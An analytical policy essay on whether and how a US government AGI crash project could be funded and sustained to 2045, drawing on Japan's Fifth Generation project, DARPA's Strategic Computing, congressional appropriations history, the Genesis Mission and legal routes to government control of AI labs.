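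The project did deliver working parallel machines, an operating system and a large body of software, but most of the software ran properly only on the project's own computers. MITI paid for two more years of work to move it to ordinary ones. When the project closed, a billion inferences a second was still a forecast for future machines.

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project's economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero". He thought this was an unfair test of basic research and that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's actual targets. He rated the project's science highly, especially for showing how much parallel computing could gain. The official evaluations need some caution, though. Shapiro (1992), an invited evaluator, described a workshop at which one logic programming researcher after another praised the project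 and urged MITI to extend it, when their field depended on the money.

The project's most useful result may have been the engineers it trained. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) credits it with teaching advanced computer science to hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Ishikawa counts only about 100 young engineers on the project itself, so the larger figure presumably includes staff at the companies that took part.

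### Strategic Computing

The Japanese announcement alarmed other governments. Stevens's *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* lists several Western research programmes it prompted, including Britain's Alvey programme. In the United States, the announcement helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) win money for its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the founding plan, said the technology was ripe and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and proposed three military applications to drive the research: a driverless vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

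Numbers in the plan could have served as a warning. The vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but the most powerful conventional computers could execute only 30 to 40 million. The plan therefore depended on computers that were at least 250 times as fast and also small and light enough to fit inside the vehicle. The route-planning software would have to apply its rules at least 70 times as fast as existing systems.

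The applications were partly a way to sell the programme. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought it foolish to promise particular products from uncertain research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to promise them and persuaded Washington to fund the work.

The main history is by Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned it, then withdrew its support, and never gave them full access to its records. They put the cost at just over $1 billion. The programme's results varied widely:

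- Speech recognition and the processing of ordinary language met or exceeded their goals.
- The navy received two useful planning systems.
- DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant after it had produced some useful components.
- DARPA also cancelled the driverless vehicle, because computer vision could not reliably make sense of what the cameras recorded. Related university research continued.
- Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, worked for particular jobs, but nobody managed to build the general-purpose version that the plan required.

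The programme also had by-products. DARPA funded MOSIS, a service that let university researchers design chips and have them made. DARPA also helped establish computers with very large numbers of processors working in parallel. DART, a logistics program, helped the US military in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme had spent on AI, but they give no supporting calculation.

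Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed in its main aim because its parts never fitted together. Faster computers were supposed to run better AI software, which would in turn run the military applications, but only the computers arrived. By the early 1990s the programme had shifted from machine intelligence to raw computing speed, and DARPA let it end without a public accounting. The programme changed managers repeatedly and went through at least eight management schemes, but they doubt that steadier management would have saved it. Apollo's engineers could plan how to join the spacecraft's parts because those parts existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing first had to invent its parts.

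John Alic judges the programme more kindly in *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology. He thinks it is misleading to call the programme a failure, because its goals were so varied and complex technologies take so long to mature. But he found few civilian spin-offs by 2003, and federal agencies and defence contractors had bought 90 per cent of the programme's best-known parallel computers.

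Several of Levin and Maas's signs were present in the early 1980s. DARPA had a list of sub-problems and a timetable for solving them, and governments on three continents were suddenly spending more on AI. But Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA misjudged where the runway began. The planners also backed the wrong methods. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, attracted some interest during Strategic Computing but lost favour before it ended.

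Both programmes were far smaller than the Manhattan Project, so it is impossible to tell from them what a hundred times the money would have done. But in 1983 no amount of money could have bought a computer fast enough for the driverless vehicle and small enough to fit inside it.

### The cost of buying computers early

A modern crash project would spend much of its money on chips. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a US project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, and about 500 times the largest run at the time of the study.

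They assume that the government pools private computing power and spends $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as NASA received at the peak of Apollo. One of their two calculations runs as follows:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. The next three terms are the annual budget, the operations per second that a dollar buys, and the number of seconds in a 100-day run. The chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, and the final 2 reflects a faster, less precise form of arithmetic. The other calculation, which projects Nvidia's sales, gives about 3 × 10²⁹.

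The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this from gas plants already planned for 2027. They leave out the effect of such large orders on chip prices, and warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. Scaling up also takes preliminary experiments, which they note more money cannot always speed up. On their figures, a project would bring large runs forward by about two years, which matters much less if transformative AI is eighteen years away than if it is three.

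Over eighteen years, the falling price of computing matters far more. If the 1.3-fold yearly gain continued, a dollar in 2045 would buy 1.3¹⁸, or about 112 times, as much computing as in 2027. A machine that cost $100 billion in 2027 would have an equivalent costing about $0.9 billion. On Berg and Ho's four-year write-off schedule for chips, a project that bought its first machines in 2027 would replace them in 2031, 2035, 2039 and 2043. The gain may slow, but even at 1.15-fold a year, a dollar would buy 12 times as much computing, which would still be a strong reason to wait.

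Suppose a project has $180 billion to spend on chips over eighteen years, and each chip lasts four years. If it spends $10 billion every year, only the chips bought in the last four years are still running at the end. If it spends $2 billion a year for fourteen years and $38 billion a year for the last four, it finishes with 3.8 times as much computing power for the same total. The second plan has a political weakness, because it depends on a future Congress multiplying the budget by nineteen.

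### What waiting loses

A government that buys nothing until the time is right for a crash project may be unable to carry one out. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch finding that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. That is longer than the Manhattan Project lasted, so a crash project of similar length could end before its power plant was finished. Suppliers of transformers, cooling equipment and chips also need orders to keep their factories and skilled workers.

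Some knowledge comes only from building. Berg and Ho note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected, even though the company had already trained several large models. A new agency without that experience would probably do worse. The by-products of the 1980s are further evidence, because the engineers Japan trained and the chip service DARPA supported kept their value after the original goals had failed.

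Early money is therefore better spent on people, power and small experiments than on a giant computing cluster. The $2 billion a year in the example would keep a team's skills current by letting it work with the latest machines. Private labs may provide much of this experience anyway, so a government that expects them to survive until the 2040s has less reason to pay for it.

### Whether the runway has already begun

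In 2020, no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which Levin and Maas took as evidence against a runway. They thought a sprint would cost more than private companies could afford. By July 2025, Berg and Ho expected existing trends to bring US spending on AI hardware to an average of about $230 billion a year, close to their figure for an Apollo-sized project. This particular evidence against a runway no longer holds.

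Other signs have strengthened too. Larger training runs have improved models fairly predictably, and in 2025 and 2026 AI systems made rapid progress in mathematics, programming and long computer tasks, where researchers can check results quickly. Several labs are trying variations on the same methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Unlike the planners of 1983, these labs already have paying customers.

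A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that current work will lead to AGI. Companies may be spending so much because better chatbots and coding tools are profitable, whether or not AGI follows. Altman also has investors to persuade. Few of the researchers in the Cybernews poll were confident that current methods are enough. Fast progress on tasks that are easy to score may be weak evidence of progress on work that takes months to judge.

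The case that there is a clear path to follow is much stronger than it was in 1983, mainly because today's systems work. But the evidence is stronger for a path to highly capable software than for a path to a machine that can do every job. A government could cheaply test for the second path by asking labs to predict, before each much larger training run, which kinds of work the new model will be able to do. A series of correct predictions about long, open-ended work would be better evidence than a rise in spending.

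If slow technology delays AGI until the 2040s, the optimistic view that a runway already existed in 2026 will have been wrong, because companies were already spending on the scale of a sprint and a real runway should have brought them to AGI within about eight years. A national project founded in 2027 on the same methods would probably have made the same mistake. A sprint of the length that Levin and Maas describe would need to begin between early 2037 and mid-2041 to succeed in January 2045.

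If governments are deliberately holding AGI back, it is already within reach of a crash project, and starting early carries a different danger. Building the largest possible cluster in 2027 would shorten the time left to make the technology safe and give each government reason to suspect that the other was about to rush to build AGI.

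## Whether the money lasts through many elections

Even a government that delays its main push until the late 2030s has to fund a smaller effort until then. In the United States, Congress has to renew that funding nearly every year. It has kept some large science programmes going for decades and cancelled others halfway through construction.

### How Congress pays for a programme

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend money that Congress has not appropriated by law. Congress can suggest a sum when it authorizes a programme, but the money for most programmes comes from 12 annual appropriations bills, which Congress is supposed to pass before 1 October. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the majority party usually needs votes from the other party. The president can then veto the bill.

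Congress rarely passes its spending bills on time. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about last year's level and generally stops them from starting anything new. Congress has to write any exceptions, known as anomalies, into the stopgap one by one. A continuing resolution hurts a growing project more than a stable one. Suppose a project has $100 billion this year and expects $120 billion next year. Six months under a continuing resolution would leave it with $50 billion instead of $60 billion, and it may be unable to sign the contract for a new data centre even if both parties in Congress want it built.

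Without a stopgap, the government shuts down. NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* counts 22 shutdowns since 1976, most of them lasting hours or days. The two longest are recent. One lasted 43 days in late 2025, and the other lasted 76 days in early 2026 but affected only the Department of Homeland Security. During a shutdown, staff who protect life and property keep working without pay, and most others go home. Even the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent home about 1,400 employees in October 2025. An agency that inspected data centres under an agreement to hold AI back could probably keep some inspectors at work, but it would be unwise to count on keeping all of them.

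One Congress cannot bind the next, so if a 2027 law promised an AGI project $122 billion a year until 2045, any later Congress could repeal it, even if the law forbade repeal. The Constitution also limits appropriations for armies to two years, although government lawyers have long held that this does not cover weapons. Contracts are harder to escape. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed banking rules, breaking promises regulators had made to savings banks. A later Congress could still cancel an AGI project, but it might have to compensate the contractors.

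Presidents can also interrupt the money. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress decides. *The Topline* (2026), an appropriations newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the White House budget director told a House subcommittee he had no plans for a rescission but would not rule out any tool.

### What eighteen years would cost

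Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4 per cent of GDP and NASA's peak spending during Apollo at 0.8 per cent. The table extends those rates over eighteen years.

| Rate of spending | Per year today | 18 years, if GDP stays constant | 18 years, if GDP grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project peak, 0.4% of GDP | $122 billion | $2.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| NASA's Apollo-era peak, 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion | $4.4 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

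Neither programme kept up its peak spending for anywhere near eighteen years. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money in three years, and by the early 1970s NASA's share of GDP had fallen to less than half its peak. Spending at even the lower rate would be about five times NASA's current budget.

Private investment is larger still. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. That is six times the Manhattan rate and three times the Apollo rate, and at that pace they would spend the whole $2.2 trillion in about three years. The comparison somewhat overstates their spending on AI development, because the total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and most of the AI hardware will serve paying customers.

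In 1942 no company was trying to build an atomic bomb, so Congress could not leave the job to industry. A member of Congress in the 2030s could ask why taxpayers should add $122 billion a year to a field where companies already spend several times as much. The project's managers would need a justification other than the amount they spend, such as security or work that companies neglect. If private investment collapsed after a few disappointing years, the government's share of spending would grow, but doubts about whether AGI was coming at all would grow too.

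The Trump administration's proposed 2027 defence budget includes the largest recent federal request of this kind. The request is for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than a third of one year's spending at the Manhattan rate, but the Pentagon describes this type of money as suited to large, one-time investments.

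### Apollo, the Super Collider and the space station

President Kennedy proposed the moon landing in May 1961, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. The programme spanned three presidents and four congressional elections. Congress was already trimming it in 1963, when it gave NASA $5.1 billion of the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. Apollo's own budget peaked at just under $3 billion in fiscal 1966 and had fallen to about $2 billion by fiscal 1969, the year of the landing.

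Some of that fall came because NASA had finished its launch sites and most of the work on the rocket, but political support was fading too. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings to save money, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972. Although Apollo had a fixed deadline, a frightening rival and an assassinated president's promise behind it, its budget stayed near the peak for only about two years, and it succeeded largely because it was quick. In fiscal 1973, twelve years after Kennedy's speech, Apollo received less than $80 million. An AGI project that started in 2027 and followed the same curve would be almost out of money by 2039.

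The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a ring-shaped tunnel 87 kilometres long under Texas. When President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987, its estimated cost was $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had reached about $11 billion. The House voted to stop the project in June 1992, by 232 to 181, and again in June 1993, by 280 to 150, but the Senate saved it both times. In October 1993 the House rejected the compromise by 282 to 143, and Congress closed the project. By then about $2 billion had been spent and roughly a quarter of the tunnel had been dug.

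Reagan announced a space station in January 1984, to be ready within a decade for about $8 billion. Nine years and several redesigns later, none of it was in orbit. On 23 June 1993 an amendment to cancel it failed in the House by 216 votes to 215. The next day the House voted by a wide margin to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider. A year later it rejected a similar amendment against the station by 278 to 155. The station's first module was launched in November 1998, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000.

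Both projects were late and over budget, and both faced a Congress determined to reduce the deficit. They differed in other ways.

| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign partners | Most of the contributions that Washington hoped for never came | Europe, Japan and Canada had signed agreements, and Russia joined later in 1993 |
| Home | A new laboratory at one site in Texas | An established agency with centres in several states |
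| Response to rising costs | The design was hard to shrink without losing the physics | NASA produced smaller and cheaper designs |
| Purpose after the Cold War | Particle physics | Research in orbit, and work for Russian rocket engineers who might otherwise have helped hostile states |

The collider's supporters could also point to suppliers in most states, so spreading contracts around the country does not explain the difference. About two dozen states had competed to host the collider, and many of their representatives lost interest once Texas had won. Some physicists in other fields testified against it because they feared for their own budgets. By contrast, the station's supporters could offer a new reason for it when the old one no longer applied. Once Russia had joined, cancelling the station became a foreign policy decision as well as a budget cut.

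Three cases, one of them decided by a single vote, are too few to establish a rule, but they do suggest which AGI projects would be easiest to cancel. A giant computing cluster on one secure site, with no foreign partners and no results until it is finished, would have most of the collider's weaknesses. A project with several sites and a design that works at different sizes would be more like the station. Secrecy would make cancellation more likely, because members of Congress find it hard to defend a programme they are not allowed to describe.

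### How often programmes end

Statistical studies cover far more cases, though few of those cases resemble a crash project. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62 per cent of US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, contrary to the common belief that agencies last forever. Agencies were more likely to end when political opponents of those who had created them came to power.

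Lewis found that 38 per cent of the agencies still existed at the end of the period he studied. By a rough calculation, that implies a yearly risk of termination of just under 5 per cent, if governments created the agencies at an even pace and each faced the same risk every year. This figure is only a starting point, because many of the agencies were much smaller than an AGI project.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked spending on every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme when its party make-up differed from that of the Congress that created it. A civilian AGI project modelled on Apollo would be the kind of programme the study covers. The sample leaves out defence, which both parties tend to fund more steadily, so a military AGI project might do better than the results imply.

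With a constant yearly cancellation risk *h*, the earlier formula for surviving eighteen budgets becomes (1 − *h*)¹⁸.

| Yearly risk of cancellation | Chance of surviving 18 years |
|---|---|
| 3% | 58% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 15% |

Nobody would notice a cut in the yearly risk from 5 to 3 per cent in any one year, but over this period it raises the chance of survival by almost half.

The risk would vary from year to year, rising when power changes hands. Of the fourteen national elections from 2000 to 2026, all but those of 2004 and 2012 changed the party in control of the White House, the House or the Senate. At that rate, about eight of the nine elections between 2028 and 2044 would do the same. If the risk is 2 per cent in a normal year and 10 per cent in a year after such a change, the chance that the money lasts through ten normal years and eight riskier ones is 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90⁸, or about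 35 per cent.

Projects also differ in ways that nobody can measure at the start. Suppose half of them face a 1 per cent risk of cancellation each year and the other half face 9 per cent. After eighteen years, 83 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second survive, or 51 per cent overall. If every project faced the average risk of 5 per cent, 40 per cent would survive. The weak projects are mostly cancelled early, so those that remain are mostly strong. A project that has already lasted ten years is therefore usually more likely to survive than a new one, unless it has broken its promises in that time.

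Survival is also a low standard, because Congress can keep a project's name and offices while underfunding its work. If the budget stays flat in dollars and prices rise 3 per cent a year, the project loses about 41 per cent of its purchasing power over eighteen years, even if Congress never votes to cut it.

### The Genesis Mission

The nearest current example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is an AI-for-science programme and does not aim to build AGI. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade. But its supporters have compared it to the Manhattan Project, and it needs money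 from one Congress after another, as a long AGI project would.

In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Genesis director Darío Gil, an energy official, acknowledges that the "decade-long endeavor" cannot reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He also says a shortage of money already limits it.

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy. Very little of this would have been extra money, since the combined request for Gil's offices was only $116 million above the year before. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the administration took the $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's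 research in physics, chemistry and biology. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget.

Both chambers refused the request. House appropriators proposed no money for the new office and $8.5 billion for the Office of Science, about $1.4 billion more than the president wanted. The committee approved the bill 34 to 25 on 20 May 2026. *House Appropriators Pass the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Energy and Water Appropriations* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the appropriators strongly supported the aims of Genesis but told the department to use each programme's money for its original purpose. They also asked for more detail on what Genesis would cost (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). In November the Senate committee released a draft that would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis across three offices, which is what the four big technology companies invest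 in about six hours. That is well under half of the original request, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same work.

Congress objected more to the source of the money than to the programme. The laboratories, universities and suppliers that support the established sciences resist when a new project takes their budgets, as other physicists resisted the collider. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, but the shift has affected individual scientists. In *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, Riddle interviewed a Yale biologist who learned in January that the federal programme behind his grant was ending, then won money from Genesis because his laboratory already used AI.

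FedScoop reports that Genesis also has commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies, and $2.5 billion from companies in computing power, access to models and similar help. However, agencies can commit only what Congress gives them. The Defense Department said in July that it was on track to contribute more than $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027 funds, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress had not yet passed a defence budget for that year.

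It still had not done so by the end of November. The regular process had broken down over matters that had nothing to do with AI. Steptoe reports that House leaders postponed a vote on the energy bill after Trump, trying to make Congress pass an elections bill, cancelled a signing ceremony for a housing law. On 1 September the House passed a continuing resolution to get past the midterms (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). It keeps the Department of Energy at 2026 funding levels until 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the 12 annual bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. By then the main dispute was over money for the war with Iran. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a Republican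 appropriator who expected another stopgap, until February or March. Congress had still not passed another stopgap on 3 December, when The Rio Times published *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, as AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports. They take control in January 2027, possibly before Congress settles the 2027 budget. AI played little part in the result. About half of voters called corruption and the cost of living crucial to their vote, and fewer said the same of AI data centres. A long AGI project would face nine more congressional elections before 2045, each of which could change who controls its budget for reasons that have little to do with AI.

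The change need not hurt Genesis. Gil says he has worked with both parties, and the Democrats' complaints about the energy bill concerned cuts to non-defence spending and a lack of openness about where money goes. Genesis's larger weakness is that it rests on an executive order. Congress did not create it, so no group of members has an interest in protecting it as their own work, and the president who takes office in January 2029 could end it without Congress. A decade-long programme would also face four more congressional elections after this one.

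### Ways to make the money last

Congress can appropriate money for several years at once. In 2026 the House passed a Senate bill to fund two immigration agencies through fiscal 2029, by 214 votes to 212 and with no Democratic support. *Scalise's Summer Update* (2026), from the office of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, says the purpose was to stop Democrats from blocking the funds. The administration wanted to get its $46 billion for AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Appropriators resisted, and those in the House called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Defense Daily reports that in late 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation.

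Money of this kind gets a project through one or two elections. But a party-line vote also ties the project to one party, and evidence from Berry, Burden and Howell suggests that this makes it a target as soon as the other party wins. A bipartisan grant takes longer to arrange but is probably safer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for fiscal 2004 to 2013 for Project BioShield, which buys vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks. Later Congresses took some of the money for other uses, but the programme lasted the full ten years and then received annual funding. However, BioShield cost only about half a billion dollars a year, while ten years at the Manhattan rate would require Congress to set aside $1.2 trillion at once.

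A tax or fee reserved for the project looks more secure. A 17 per cent levy on the four technology companies' planned investment for 2026 would raise $122 billion. But it would raise less whenever companies lost faith in AI, which is also when the project would most need independent support. Income from publicly owned shares in AI companies would have the same defect.

A reserved source of income also does not guarantee that anyone may spend it. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a fee into a federal fund for the disposal of their waste. Congress kept control of spending from the fund and stopped paying for the work after the Obama administration abandoned the planned site in Nevada. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, but the country has no permanent site for the waste. Congress can remove this obstacle by letting an agency spend without annual approval, as a Democratic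 Congress did in 2010 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. In 2025, however, a Republican Congress cut the maximum that the bureau could draw by almost half.

Spreading contracts across many districts gives more members of Congress a reason to vote for a project, and Genesis has begun to do this. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards involving 342 institutions, including 142 universities and 157 companies, and reports applications from all 50 states. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports a further $159 million in awards in October. But the collider shows that spreading contracts doesn't guarantee a project's survival, and awards are easier to withdraw than buildings. The Energy Department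 terminated $9 billion worth of projects, and in May House appropriators voted down an attempt to reverse that decision.

Spreading the work across states also has drawbacks. Researchers training one large model gain little from splitting the work among forty states, and contractors who depend on a project may keep it going after it has stopped being useful, which is one form of capture. Spreading the work suits small experiments, staff training and power supply better than a single large cluster, so it fits the low-cost early years of a back-loaded project, which in the earlier example cost $2 billion a year. Congress already funds research on that scale in most years without much argument.

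None of these devices would supply the sudden increase in funding a sprint needs. If the right moment to start came in 2038, the project would have to ask that year's Congress for perhaps nineteen times its previous budget. A protected fund might keep experienced staff and a tested plan ready for that request, but Congress would still decide, and most of its members would probably not have been in office when the project began.

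## Who owns the labs when governments change

An election can change who controls the labs as well as who pays for them. If the US government takes some power over AI companies in 2027, at least three presidents will hold that power before 2045, and each can use it, extend it or give it up. How easily they can do so depends on the legal route the first president took.

### The Defense Production Act

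The most readily available law is the Defense Production Act. It gives defence orders priority and offers loans, purchases and subsidies to firms that expand production for defence, but on a modest scale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single shortage generally need an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act's fund can carry over only $750 million in unspent money each year, enough to cover about two days of spending on an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

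The Act no longer lets a president take a company's property. Congress let that power, which was in the 1950 version, expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The group counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every 17 months. At that pace, the Act would need another dozen renewals by 2045.

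Congress has recently renewed the Defense Production Act only for short periods. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November. A month later it moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of the current stopgap law, probably until the stopgap ends on 11 December. The Act was still in use in October 2026, when Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

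A president can revoke an order made under the Defense Production Act even faster than Congress can let the Act lapse. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office, less than fifteen months later. Contracts last longer because, as the law firm Haynes Boone points out, contracts and commitments already made under the Act remain in force when part of it lapses. A government that wanted its control to survive would therefore sign long contracts with the labs while it could.

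In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031, set conditions on using it to buy shares, and limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit on priority orders may be weaker than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force. By August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

### Seizure

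In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. No law authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered granting such a power in 1947 and rejected it. Truman gave the mills back and the strike went ahead.

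Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. A president who seized OpenAI without a new law would be in a weak legal position, since Congress ended the president's general power to requisition property in 1953. The military conscription law still gives the president a narrower power to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote that provision with factories in mind, and using it against an AI lab would lead to a lawsuit.

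If Congress did authorize a seizure, the next president could return the company by signing an order. Repealing the law would be harder, because a president who wanted to keep the power could veto the repeal. A seizure law passed in one emergency might therefore remain available to every later president.

Returning a nationalized lab to its former owners would also not restore the earlier situation. A government that returns a steel mill gives back the furnaces, but one that returns a lab could keep copies of its model weights. No law can make researchers stay during a seizure or come back after it.

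### Purchase, shares and rescue

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, which normally means the market price. A forced purchase therefore requires a large appropriation as well as legal authority. A later government can reverse the purchase by selling the company, but only for what it is worth by then. If the purchase price reflected high hopes of AGI by 2030 and AGI did not come, taxpayers would bear the loss. Some labs would also be hard to separate from their parent companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its models run throughout Google's products.

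Shares are easier to acquire. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025 without clear government-wide authority from Congress, according to *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. The lack of clear authority also leaves few rules to stop a later president from selling the stakes at a bad time or a low price. Some of the holdings are "golden shares", which give the government a veto over particular decisions. A president can stop using the veto without selling the shares, and the next president can start using it again.

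A rescue gives the government control when the owners have little bargaining power. In 2009 the Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and its predecessor, and took 61 per cent of the new company. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost more than $10 billion. The federal government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, supposedly for a short time. It still controlled them in 2025, after four presidents had held office without settling how to release them.

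Both rescues relied on laws that Congress passed in 2008 in response to the financial crisis. No equivalent law exists for AI companies, so a failing lab would go through ordinary bankruptcy unless Congress acted quickly.

### Two plans for public shares

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, describes it as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint board members and pay dividends to Americans. If every share carries one vote, half the stock would let the fund block any decision that needs a majority, but not pass one alone.

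Three days later Trump told reporters that he had spoken to all the companies about a "partnership" with the public. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that officials had discussed having companies voluntarily hand over shares, with the returns possibly going to households. Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. The two plans differ mainly in how much control the government would have. Sanders wants it to be able to stop harmful decisions, while Trump spoke about sharing the profits and making AI more popular.

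A later Congress could repeal Sanders's law, but giving the shares back would be awkward. Many people who owned stock when the tax took effect would have since sold it, so a refund to current shareholders would reward the wrong people. The government would be more likely to sell the shares, but selling half of several giant companies without depressing their share prices could take years.

Dividends might protect either scheme. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who propose to cut it meet strong resistance. But a fund that owns AI companies has nothing to pay out until the companies make money. Lichtenberg cites OpenAI's internal projections of $44 billion in total losses from 2023 to 2029. If AGI and its profits come only in the 2040s, the fund could go its first decade or more without the regular payments that would win it supporters.

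### If investors lose patience

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the AI business may never be profitable. Frontier models are expensive to train, lose most of their value within months and closely resemble one another, while developers of open models a few months behind give theirs away. If shareholders give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies. The research teams would become something like national laboratories, and the data centres would become regulated public utilities under local or regional ownership. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and pay would fall to civil service levels.

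A long wait for AGI makes this plan more relevant because investors discount distant profits. If they require a return of 15 per cent a year, a dollar of profit three years away is worth 66 cents to them today (1 ÷ 1.15³), and a dollar eighteen years away is worth 8 cents (1 ÷ 1.15¹⁸). Moving the date from 2030 to 2045 therefore cuts the present value of the same profit by almost nine tenths. Labs could no longer raise much money on the promise of AGI and would have to fund themselves from sales.

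Some labs may be able to do without a rescue. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of almost $47 billion in May 2026 and that the company was heading for its first profitable quarter. A lab with profits like that does not need a rescue, however late AGI arrives. A rescue plan suits companies that spend far more than they take in from sales, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

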